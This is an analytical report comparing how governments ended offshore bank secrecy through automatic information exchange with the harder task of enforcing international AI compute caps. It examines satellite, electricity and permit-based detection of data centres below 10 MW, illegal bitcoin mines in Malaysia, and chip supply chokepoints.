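Before automatic exchange, a tax authority had to request information from a haven, and could do so only for a specific taxpayer it already had good reason to suspect. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, report that the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010. Yet one Swiss bank had admitted in 2008 that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

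In April 2009 the G20 countries threatened havens with economic sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties allowing such requests. Every haven agreed within five days. By the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 had declared the era of bank secrecy over.

Johannesen and Zucman tested that declaration with confidential Bank for International Settlements figures on the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, for every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the French-Swiss treaty with deposits that no treaty covered. On average, a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Roughly half of the deposits probably belonged to companies and others with no personal income tax to evade, so the evaders' deposits may have fallen by about 22%.

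Most of that money did not return to its owners' countries. Each treaty that a country signed with a haven raised its residents' deposits in havens without such a treaty by about 1.2%. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, grew by 60% between 2007 and 2011, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. In one French case, secret recordings captured a wealth manager discussing $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

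A complete network between havens and other countries would have needed about 11,000 treaties, but havens had only about 1,000 by mid-2011. They had also inflated their totals by signing treaties with each other, which made up almost a third of those they signed in 2009. An agreement on compute would have the same weakness if it left out a few countries willing to host clusters, although a developer could not move a cluster as quickly as a depositor can move money.

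### How automatic exchange works

The G20 endorsed automatic exchange of information in 2013. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets international tax standards, published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) the next year. The first countries exchanged data in 2017, and most others, including Switzerland, followed in 2018. Suppose that the dentist in Lyon still has her account in Singapore, in the name of a British Virgin Islands company that belongs to a trust in Jersey. The system should now work like this:

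1. The bank in Singapore establishes where the account holder is resident for tax. Because the holder is a company that only collects investment income, the bank must also find out who ultimately owns or controls it, which leads through the trust to the dentist.
2. Once a year the bank reports the balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to the tax authority in Singapore.
3. That authority forwards the report to France, which does not have to ask for it or suspect anyone.
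4. The French tax authority matches the report to a taxpayer. Denmark, for example, uses tax numbers, names, birth dates and addresses.
5. The French authority compares the report with the dentist's tax return. If she has left the income out, it can send her a letter or audit her.

The dentist's best chance comes when the company opens its account and declares itself active or passive. A company counts as active if less than half of its income is passive (interest, dividends, rent and the like) and less than half of its assets produce such income. A bank does not have to look for the owners of an active company. The bank should check the declaration, but checking costs money and may lose the bank a client.

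This matters because companies hold much of the money. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, describes data from 16 countries in which companies and other legal entities held 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. About half of that wealth was in active entities. Banks and tax authorities also have trouble with passive entities. Tax authorities that shared their figures could match 82–96% of the accounts that individuals held directly, but Denmark and Britain could match only 60% of passive entities to their true owners.

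The dentist might instead put a firm she controls in charge of the reporting. The CRS allows a bank to leave the reporting to clients that count as financial institutions, such as funds and trust companies. A shell company can qualify fairly easily if an outside manager handles part of its portfolio. Bomare and Collin, whose work Parrinello summarises, studied leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries kept there, because that duty fell on smaller, less regulated firms, some of them controlled by their own clients.

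She could also buy something the CRS does not cover, such as a house, gold or cryptocurrency. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or some $45 billion, went into British property. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to exchange data on crypto-assets and 50 on property, with the first exchanges due in 2028. For property, however, they have promised only information they have readily available, and no bank or other third party will have to supply it in a standard form.

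Some countries sell citizenship for as little as $100,000, and a bank may then report a client's account to the country that issued the passport instead of the country where the client lives. Langenmayr and Zyska found that deposits in havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50% after the sales began.

Finally, the system depends on which governments take part. The United States does not participate in the CRS and runs a separate system. Many poor countries are outside the CRS because a country must be able to send data before it can receive any, and their tax authorities lack the means to do so. Some governments have also used this rule to justify withholding data from developing countries. Developing countries that have joined do benefit. In 2024 they received data on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion, about six times the value of the accounts they reported to others,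 according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026).

### How much hidden wealth has come to light

The best evidence on whether this policing works is from Denmark, whose tax authority gave researchers every report it received from foreign banks, about 650,000 a year. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) links these reports to Danes' tax returns, wealth and cross-border bank transfers.

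They first looked for people bringing money home. For each year, they compared transfers to Danes from their own accounts in havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, such as wages and fees, which the CRS should not have affected. The two series moved together until 2012. After the CRS was announced, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to transfers from other people's accounts. The recipients' reported wealth rose by a krone for each krone they brought back, so the tax authority had evidently not known about the money before.

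Boas and colleagues estimate that without the reform Danes would have had about 30 billion kroner hidden in foreign accounts in their own names in 2019. The reform changed what happened to most of it:

| Outcome by 2019 | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought the money back to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners kept it abroad but began to declare it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Banks reported it, but owners still did not declare it | 3.6 | 12% |
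| Money stayed hidden | 7.3 | 24% |

Auditors had recovered only part of the tax on the wealth in the third row, so Boas and colleagues put the reduction achieved so far at 67% and estimate that further audits could add another 9%. Their rounded figure is 70%, with a statistical uncertainty range of 56% to 95%. They know less about money Danes hold through companies. But transfers to Danes from accounts that probably belonged to shell companies rose by about 500% relative to the comparison group, so many of those owners seem to have reacted too.

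They also estimated how many expected reports never arrived. About 20,000 Danes transferred money to or from their own accounts in the same foreign country in both 2019 and 2020, so each must have had an account there at the end of 2019. The tax authority could match only 48% of them to a report. It could match 68% of all the reports it received, so poor matching explains some of the shortfall. The rest implies that foreign banks failed to report about 30% of these people, through either a loophole or a breach of the rules. The unreported accounts seem to have been smaller than average, holding about 17% of the group's foreign wealth.

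Denmark may be a favourable case. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, cautions that countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less. But the same banks send reports in the same format to more than 100 countries, and later studies of France, South Africa and Colombia also point to large gains. Enforcement by the havens also matters. Parrinello cites research by Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues in which strict enforcement increased repatriation by up to 73%, while lax enforcement produced no response.

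The worldwide figures are harder to interpret. Faye and colleagues estimate that households held about $13 trillion in financial assets offshore in 2023, roughly 10% of world GDP or 7% of household financial wealth. Neither share has shown a clear trend since 2001. Because it is legal to hold money abroad and declare it, the total can stay the same while evasion falls, so a steady total doesn't show that the reforms failed. Faye and colleagues infer that tax evasion can no longer be the main reason for holding wealth offshore, though they acknowledge that transparency may still be patchy.

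Governments exchanged data on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion in 2024, according to the latest official count, in the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). The OECD links the exchange system to over €135 billion in tax, interest and penalties. The €13 trillion is close to the estimate of offshore wealth, but it includes the everyday accounts of people who have worked or studied abroad, so it does not show that banks now report all offshore wealth. For havens alone, Parrinello estimates that reported wealth is about 40% below what researchers believe is there. The EU Tax Observatory's figures for how much of the world's offshore wealth remains untaxed are scenarios that extend the Danish result to other countries, so they add no independent evidence.

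### Why havens and their banks cooperated

Havens had profited from secrecy for decades, and their governments gain no tax revenue by reporting foreigners. They changed their minds largely because of the importance of the American financial system. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, a foreign bank that does not report its American clients to the US tax authority faces withholding taxes, which the payer deducts before the money reaches the bank. Few international banks can do without American investments, and Boas and colleagues report that almost all financial institutions agreed to share information. The act then became a model for other countries, and *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (2025) traces the G20's decision to its example.

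A haven's banks also need correspondent banks, which are larger banks abroad that make payments for them. A small bank in Vanuatu with no branch in New York can send dollars only through an account at a bank that has access to the American payment system. If the larger bank fears a fine for handling dirty money, it can close the account, which makes it hard for the small bank's customers to spend their dollars abroad. The US government does not need the cooperation of Vanuatu's government for this to happen.

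The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses the same fear. Its grey list names countries with serious gaps in their controls that they have promised to close. Listing carries no automatic sanctions, but foreign banks tend to examine payments from a listed country more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive.

The 2009 campaign, which used a similar OECD list of 42 havens, is evidence that a list backed by sanctions can produce promises quickly. It is also evidence that havens will do the minimum, since they had to sign 12 treaties and signed exactly 12, some of them useless. Automatic exchange required more of havens, and they did more. The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* reports that 97% of jurisdictions have delivered on their commitment to exchange information. But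 sending data is easier than making banks collect it properly. Boas and colleagues cite a 2023 OECD assessment that rated 36% of 101 jurisdictions non-compliant or only partially compliant.

The United States did more than any other country to end bank secrecy elsewhere, but nobody has comparable leverage over it. Boas and colleagues write that the participation of all large offshore centres has left evaders no obvious place to go, but they count the United States as a participant because of FATCA, under which it gives other countries less information than the CRS requires. Faye and colleagues estimate that the share of the world's offshore wealth held in the United States grew from 2% in 2001 to 10% in 2023, and they cite research suggesting that depositors moved money there from havens that had joined the CRS. Some of the growth probably has other causes.

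### Foreign-owned property in Dubai

Foreign tax authorities have had great difficulty learning who owns flats in Dubai, even though apartment towers are easy to see. Most of what researchers know comes from leaked property records. In *Who owns offshore real estate?*, Alstadsæter, Planterose and colleagues (2022) used records of about 800,000 properties to estimate that foreigners owned at least $146 billion of property in the city in 2020. This was 27% of the total and about twice as much as foreigners owned in London. Relative to the GDP of the owners' home countries, the largest holdings by far belonged to owners from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a small Caribbean tax haven, which suggests that many of the real owners came from elsewhere.

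*Who Owns Offshore Real Estate?* (Alstadsæter, Collin and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, covers only housing and only owners who live abroad. Their share rose from nearly nothing in 2005 to 30%, or $68 billion, in 2019. Including foreigners who live in Dubai makes the share higher. *Foreign investment in the Dubai housing market, 2020-2024* (Alstadsæter, Collin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that all foreign nationals together hold around 43% of the value of the city's housing.

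Norway allows a direct test of whether the owners' home governments knew about the properties. The researchers found 172 Norwegian tax residents in the leaked records and compared their properties with those on file with the Norwegian tax authority. In a conference presentation, Alstadsæter (2023) estimated that 70% of the properties were unreported. In the revised study, Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate an evasion rate of 80%. The rate for offshore bank accounts was not much higher before automatic exchange.

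Alstadsæter and colleagues also find that people bought property in Dubai to shield money from sanctions, not only for tax reasons, and that Russian interest boomed after the invasion of Ukraine. The Financial Action Task Force put the United Arab Emirates on its grey list in March 2022, just as this boom began, and kept it there for almost two years. The listing may have worried the country's banks, but it evidently did not deter these buyers.

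The leak was possible only because someone in Dubai had recorded the owners, but the Norwegian tax authority did not get those records. Seeing the buildings could not replace them, because the offence was an omission from a tax return in Norway. A compute cap would forbid an activity inside the data centre itself, so a coalition could learn more from looking at a suspicious data centre than a tax inspector can from looking at a block of flats.

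### Which policing tasks finance does well

Governments are now good at finding bank accounts and at identifying owners who use their own names. They are much worse at identifying the people behind companies and at finding wealth in forms that no financial institution has to report.

The rules on financial havens hardly limit the movement of money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks in Switzerland managed almost half of the world's offshore wealth. By 2023 their share was 22%, according to Faye and colleagues, while the share of Asian centres had risen from 19% in 2001 to 37%. Part of this reflects Asia's economic growth, but clients looking for secrecy were also free to move their money. Automatic exchange of account information has made such moves less useful. A bank in Hong Kong has to report a French client just as a bank in Zurich does, so the French tax authority no longer needs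 to stop the money from moving.

Pressure has worked well on small havens, and on banks nearly everywhere, but it has not brought the United States into the CRS.

Checking that evasion has stopped is still laborious. Boas and colleagues ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on 3,655 taxpayers whose foreign banks had reported noticeably more income than the taxpayers had declared. Auditors examined the 100 largest discrepancies and a random sample of the rest. They concluded that 78% of the whole group had underreported, but only about 45% of the 100 with the largest discrepancies. Many of those 100 cases were bank errors or income entered in the wrong box of the tax return. Danes failed to declare at least 16% of the interest and dividends that foreign banks had reported, whereas an earlier study put evasion on income reported by Danish employers and banks below 1%. Danish officials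 can't easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore for sending bad data, though they can make a Danish bank correct its data.

A tax authority can tolerate slow and imperfect checks because it can still collect the tax years later, with a penalty, but a coalition would have to catch a forbidden training run before it ended.

Tax authorities can also draw on third-party records that would be hard to reproduce for compute. Owners of hidden money eventually want to invest or spend it, so it usually passes through banks, brokers and other intermediaries that keep records for their own purposes. Governments only had to make those firms share their records. Boas and colleagues could detect the missing foreign reports because Danish banks had recorded the other end of the transfers. A developer that runs its own cluster has no such intermediary for its computations. The electricity company and the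 chip supplier record what they deliver, but not what the chips are training.

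## How small an AI cluster can be and still be found

Governments could probably find almost any AI data centre that draws 10 MW or more (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) if its operator isn't trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten base this figure on a single analysis that included very few small sites. At 1 MW, a data centre looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above, and at 0.1 MW it fits in a shipping container. Tax authorities don't have this problem, because banks report small accounts in much the same way as large ones.

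### What satellite images show

A coalition watching a haven would probably start with satellites, because a satellite operator does not need permission from the country below. Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory by the combination of cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which are enough to show that someone has cleared land or put up a large building. To identify the cooling units, an analyst needs commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres, which are sharp enough to count the fans.

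Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting its cooling fans, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat and the fans indicate how much heat the site can get rid of. On one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit document. Where Epoch AI could check its model against other evidence of a site's power, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst mistakes one kind of equipment for another. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

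Some data centres, including the largest AI data centre in the world, have no cooling equipment outside. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the Indiana site cools its chips directly with air. Its first seven buildings had about 398 MW of IT power in total, or 57 MW each. Without outdoor cooling equipment to observe, Epoch AI tracked construction by the roofs and generators, and assumed that each building would be operating about five months after its roof was complete. A campus of eighteen such buildings is easy to spot, but a single one would be harder to recognise. Epoch AI expects designs like this to become less practical as companies fit more computing power into each building.

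Satellite images are very good for checking claims about a site that analysts already know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirms it. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that the foundations were unfinished. The steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August.

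The other case study is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Officials had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Images also helped to estimate the site's power supply. A newer substation looked roughly the same size as one whose capacity the local utility had published as about 150 MW, and the utility later announced that xAI would receive another 150 MW there.

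Finding a site from scratch is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it may not be feasible even for very large data centres, because the buildings can look too generic. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, before Khazna had announced anything, shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Researchers usually start with a location from another source. For example, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took addresses from an online directory and used images to confirm them. Epoch AI started with less in Mississippi, where it had read only that Amazon was building in Madison County. Its analysts searched images of the county until they found a large area of cleared land, then recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

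Software might eventually do such searches automatically. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on free satellite images with ten-metre pixels. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% for data centres, a measure that combines the share of real data centres a model recognises with how often it is right when it picks one. This was one of the best results for any type of infrastructure, but the task was easier than a search. Every image was centred on a known facility, and the model only had to choose its type from a short list that included airports, power plants and data centres. In a real search, it would have to distinguish data centres from every other building in the country.

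Cost would not stop a government from searching a whole country with satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial images at between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging a country the size of Malaysia (about 330,000 square kilometres) once would cost around $5 million. That is a lot for a research group but little for a coalition that includes the United States and China, which also have their own satellites.

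An outsider who finds a data centre may still not know whether it contains AI chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) sorts data centres with a statistical model that uses features including power capacity, cooling and equipment density. Because companies disclose so little, the researchers use the model to screen sites and give borderline cases partial weight, rather than classifying every site as AI or non-AI.

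### Heat, electricity records, papers and people

Thermal images can help show whether a data centre is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes how the analytics company SynMax flew a thermal drone over a 300 MW project in Vineland, New Jersey, in March 2026 because it suspected that the site was behind schedule. A haven's government can bar foreign drones and aircraft from its airspace, so the coalition would need thermal satellites there. The Federation of American Scientists expects HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 with pixels as small as 3.5 metres, to pick up useful heat patterns from data centres, but leaves testing this to future research.

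Electric utilities can search their records for customers whose consumption is high and hardly changes between day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which would be conspicuous on most grids. Utilities can also see a 10 MW load, but many other customers have one. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and the 137 American cryptocurrency mines identified by the US government, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. A search would therefore produce a list of suspects to check against satellite images. In a haven, the coalition could get these records only if the host or its utility cooperated, or if someone leaked them.

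Much of what Epoch AI knows about American sites comes from permits. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Some applications also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. At New Carlisle, an air permit for fourteen more buildings suggests that the site will grow to 2.3 GW of facility power. Companies also disclose details themselves. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 of its chips were running in Indiana. A haven's government could decline to publish permits, and a developer defying a cap there would have less reason to boast about its chips, though it might still want to impress investors.

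Suppliers and informants are more promising because the coalition can reach some of them without the host's help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal an undeclared site. Many of those suppliers would be in coalition countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers human sources, such as spies and whistleblowers, highly feasible and usable within a year. Such sources are less useful against small sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention, although a project spread across many small sites would need more accomplices. A host government can also make it dangerous to talk to foreigners.

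Network traffic and vibrations are less useful for finding a cluster. The chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data inside the building, where outsiders can't observe it, and vibration sensors have to be close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten see these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion. An inspector who goes inside can determine whether a cluster is there, but only with the host's consent.

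### Why detection becomes harder below 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes. The largest, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, draws about 100 MW, which puts it in the range of the sites that Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists study. The cooling equipment changes as the sites get smaller:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. It typically uses an array of tall cooling towers on the ground or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. This equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips themselves fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of the rest do, so a large array beside such a small building is suspicious.
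- A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs to remove only 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same ones.
- A site with 100 H100-equivalents, at 0.1 MW, fits in a 12-metre container. Its outdoor units look like those of ordinary air conditioning.

Detection becomes much harder as a cluster shrinks from 10 MW to 1 MW because the type of equipment changes. Sharper images would show the chillers on a 1 MW site more clearly, but an analyst still couldn't tell whether they were cooling chips or frozen food.

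The 10 MW figure comes from a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four sites are too few to establish much, since a program that recognises half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

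Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites were in the sample, or how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. That error rate matters in a search, because a program that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million it examined.

They acknowledge that their figure depends on this one analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but smaller sites might also be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they disclose. The smallest detectable site could also be larger than 10 MW, because their argument assumes that a 10 MW site has distinctive cooling equipment outside. Each of the first buildings at New Carlisle draws more than five times as much power and has no such equipment outside.

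### How many ordinary buildings look the same

Suppose a coalition suspects there is a forbidden cluster somewhere in a country with a million commercial buildings, which have the same mix of cooling equipment as American ones. The number of buildings the coalition's analysts would have to rule out depends on the size of the cluster. The table uses figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from an American survey of commercial buildings and a 2023 estimate of the world's data centres.

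| Size of site | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment outside | Data centres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | None | One known AI site |
| 10 MW | About 30,000 with some kind of cooling tower, but far fewer with a large array | 335 to 1,325 |
| 0.1 MW | About 430,000 with packaged air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The single site in the top row is New Carlisle, the only one Epoch AI lists with more than 1,000 MW of IT power. The range for 10 MW has a 70% chance of containing the true number, and is probably too low because the estimate missed some Chinese data centres and some that companies run for themselves. The number has presumably also grown since 2023.

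Ordinary buildings need far less than 1 GW of electricity, so the analysts could check the country's few large industrial sites one by one.

Analysts searching for the 10 MW site would have far too many buildings to visit if they checked all 30,000 with a cooling tower. But most of those towers are small rooftop units, and the analysts would be looking for a cooling array large enough for 10 MW beside a fairly small building. This would shorten the list greatly, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate by how much. If the electricity company cooperated, its records would shorten the list further, because very few ordinary buildings of that size use 10 MW day and night.

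Neither method would help much with the 0.1 MW site. Its air conditioning looks like that of 430,000 other buildings, and many shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges have a similar electricity bill. Without a tip-off, the coalition would have to send inspectors into the buildings. A hundred teams, each inspecting five buildings a day, would need 860 working days, or more than three years, to visit them all.

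### Illegal bitcoin mines in Malaysia

Malaysia has spent years looking for small, continuous loads of this kind. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers day and night to earn cryptocurrency, and some steal the electricity. Malaysia has no specific law on mining, but tampering with or bypassing a meter is an offence. *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises using stolen power for mining between 2020 and August 2025. The thefts cost it 4.6 billion ringgit, or $1.11 billion.

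Most of these mines were probably small. In one operation in October 2022, officers seized 349 machines from five vacant premises around Kajang, near the capital, according to the Energy Commission's *ST Seizes Bitcoin Machines Worth Over RM2 Million in An OPS RENJAT* (2022). That is about 70 machines per site. If each machine used 1.5 to 3 kilowatts, as mining equipment typically does, each site drew roughly 0.1 to 0.2 MW. If the Kajang mines were typical, Tenaga Nasional has found thousands of loads of a size that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be undetectable from electricity records.

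Investigators in Malaysia used other evidence besides electricity records to find illegal bitcoin miners. *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*, by Weeks, Chan and Ismail, describes drones that look for unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, police with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use, and residents who report strange noises. Tenaga Nasional has also introduced smart-meter monitoring and a database of suspicious premises, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). A deputy energy minister has warned homeowners that they may be held responsible for what their tenants do, which gives landlords a reason to report illegal mining.

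But these miners were much easier to find than an AI cluster of the same size would be, because they were stealing electricity. Theft creates a gap between the electricity a utility sends to a neighbourhood and the electricity it bills there. A cluster that uses a steady 0.1 MW and whose operator pays the bill on time creates no gap, so the utility has no financial reason to look for it.

Even with this advantage, Malaysia has not got rid of the mines. In Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026), the deputy minister puts current losses at 700 million ringgit a year, not much below the average of about 800 million from 2020 to August 2025. In Melaka state, cases rose from 30 in 2024 to 85 in 2025, and losses almost tripled, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026). More thorough searching may explain some of that increase. Nobody knows how many mines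 the utility has missed, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the 13,827 it found.

### Sites that nobody has looked for

Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share is between 30% and 78%. The database lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. The gap in coverage might suggest that even large clusters can escape notice. A year earlier, in November 2025, the database covered about 15%, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported. Koopmanschap and Barten used that figure when they wrote that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

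Most of the missing capacity is probably in places that Epoch AI has not yet studied. The group has concentrated on the largest sites, most of them in the United States. It mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing. Coverage tripled in a year as it extended its search. Some of the sites it added were new, but few were probably secret, since the group says it finds sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases.

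China best illustrates the difference between a site that nobody has looked for and one that someone has hidden. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, describes a national network of more than 250 AI data centres. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 China already had 60 "intelligent computing centres" and 633 other large data centres. Epoch AI's database lists only 96 sites worldwide, so most of these Chinese sites must be missing from it, even though other researchers know they exist.

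We can't infer much from Epoch AI's success about whether outsiders can find small clusters, because the sites it has found average about 157 MW, more than fifteen times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult. A fair test would have analysts search for 10 MW sites in a region where someone else has a complete list of them. The analysts would not see the list until they had finished, and it would then be used to count both their misses and their false alarms.

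### If the operator tries to hide the site

Deliberate concealment could raise the size below which detection is unreliable by up to a factor of ten. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They say the effect of concealment is very uncertain and needs more study. Records of who owns the world's chips suggest a rough upper limit on the order of a million chips for any single hidden cluster, but almost all clusters now operating are smaller than that.

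Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, so an operator who defeats one might not defeat the other. But a haven's government could deny the coalition electricity records, permits, overflights and inspections all at once, leaving it with satellites, foreign suppliers and informants. Detection estimates that assume every method is available would therefore be too optimistic for havens, where detection matters most.

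Whether these limits are good enough depends on the cap. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed would need about four months to perform 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed caps. Finishing sooner would require an even larger site, so a coalition enforcing that cap would have a good chance of finding a cluster in time, even if the operator tried to hide it. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 could exceed the cap in about twelve days, and a coalition could not be confident of finding it if the operator took precautions.

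Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could complete a forbidden training run in about four months. Searching from outside would be almost useless for finding a cluster that small, so the treaty would have to rely on tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments could ensure that every new chip went to a monitored facility, they would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began.

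## Whether a haven can be denied chips

A coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could probably stop a haven from buying new AI chips in large numbers. It would have much more trouble with chips that reached the haven before the agreement began. It would also struggle if China stayed out, because Chinese companies already make enough AI chips to fill a frontier-scale cluster.

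### What each supplier could refuse

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and quickly feeds it to the logic. A manufacturer prints the logic on silicon with a lithography machine, then joins it to the memory in a single package. The first three rows of the table use the chokepoints that Koopmanschap and Barten identify.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What a refusal would prevent |
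|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced type | Building a factory for advanced chips |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Having chips of the haven's own design made abroad |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Assembling modern AI chips, even with logic from another source |
| Chip design | Mainly Nvidia (United States) | Buying the best finished chips |

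A haven that wanted to make its own chips would need every stage of production, so suppliers at any one stage could stop it by refusing to help, although for memory all three firms would have to refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret.

But a haven would be much more likely to buy finished chips, and it needs only one willing seller. The seller could be a chip company, a server manufacturer, a cloud provider with spare chips or a smuggler. ASML's monopoly keeps a haven from becoming self-sufficient but doesn't stop it from importing servers, so the coalition has to control resale.

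The governments behind these firms also have to want to deny a haven chips. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes how quickly American policy changed. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI computing power to most countries. The Trump administration dropped the caps, and in May announced a partnership under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Egan supports such partnerships, with safeguards, partly because she fears too many restrictions would alienate allies and encourage them to look for other suppliers.

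### China's own production

The most likely alternative supplier is Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. CFR, an American think tank, also estimated 4% for 2026, using the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips, and expected the figure to fall to 2% in 2027.

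Memory is Huawei's biggest problem. Its leading chip of 2025 contained logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, and Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese manufacturers can also fit only about half as many transistors into a given area of a logic chip as TSMC can. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

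The chokepoints have therefore held back a country with a huge domestic market and, according to Egan, a state fund of nearly $100 billion for making its own semiconductors. A small haven would have no realistic chance of doing better.

However, a small fraction of Nvidia's output is still a lot of computing power for a haven. Even 1% of its output this year would be 230,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100,000, which could exceed the loosest proposed cap in about four months, would take about a ninth of Huawei's production in 2026.

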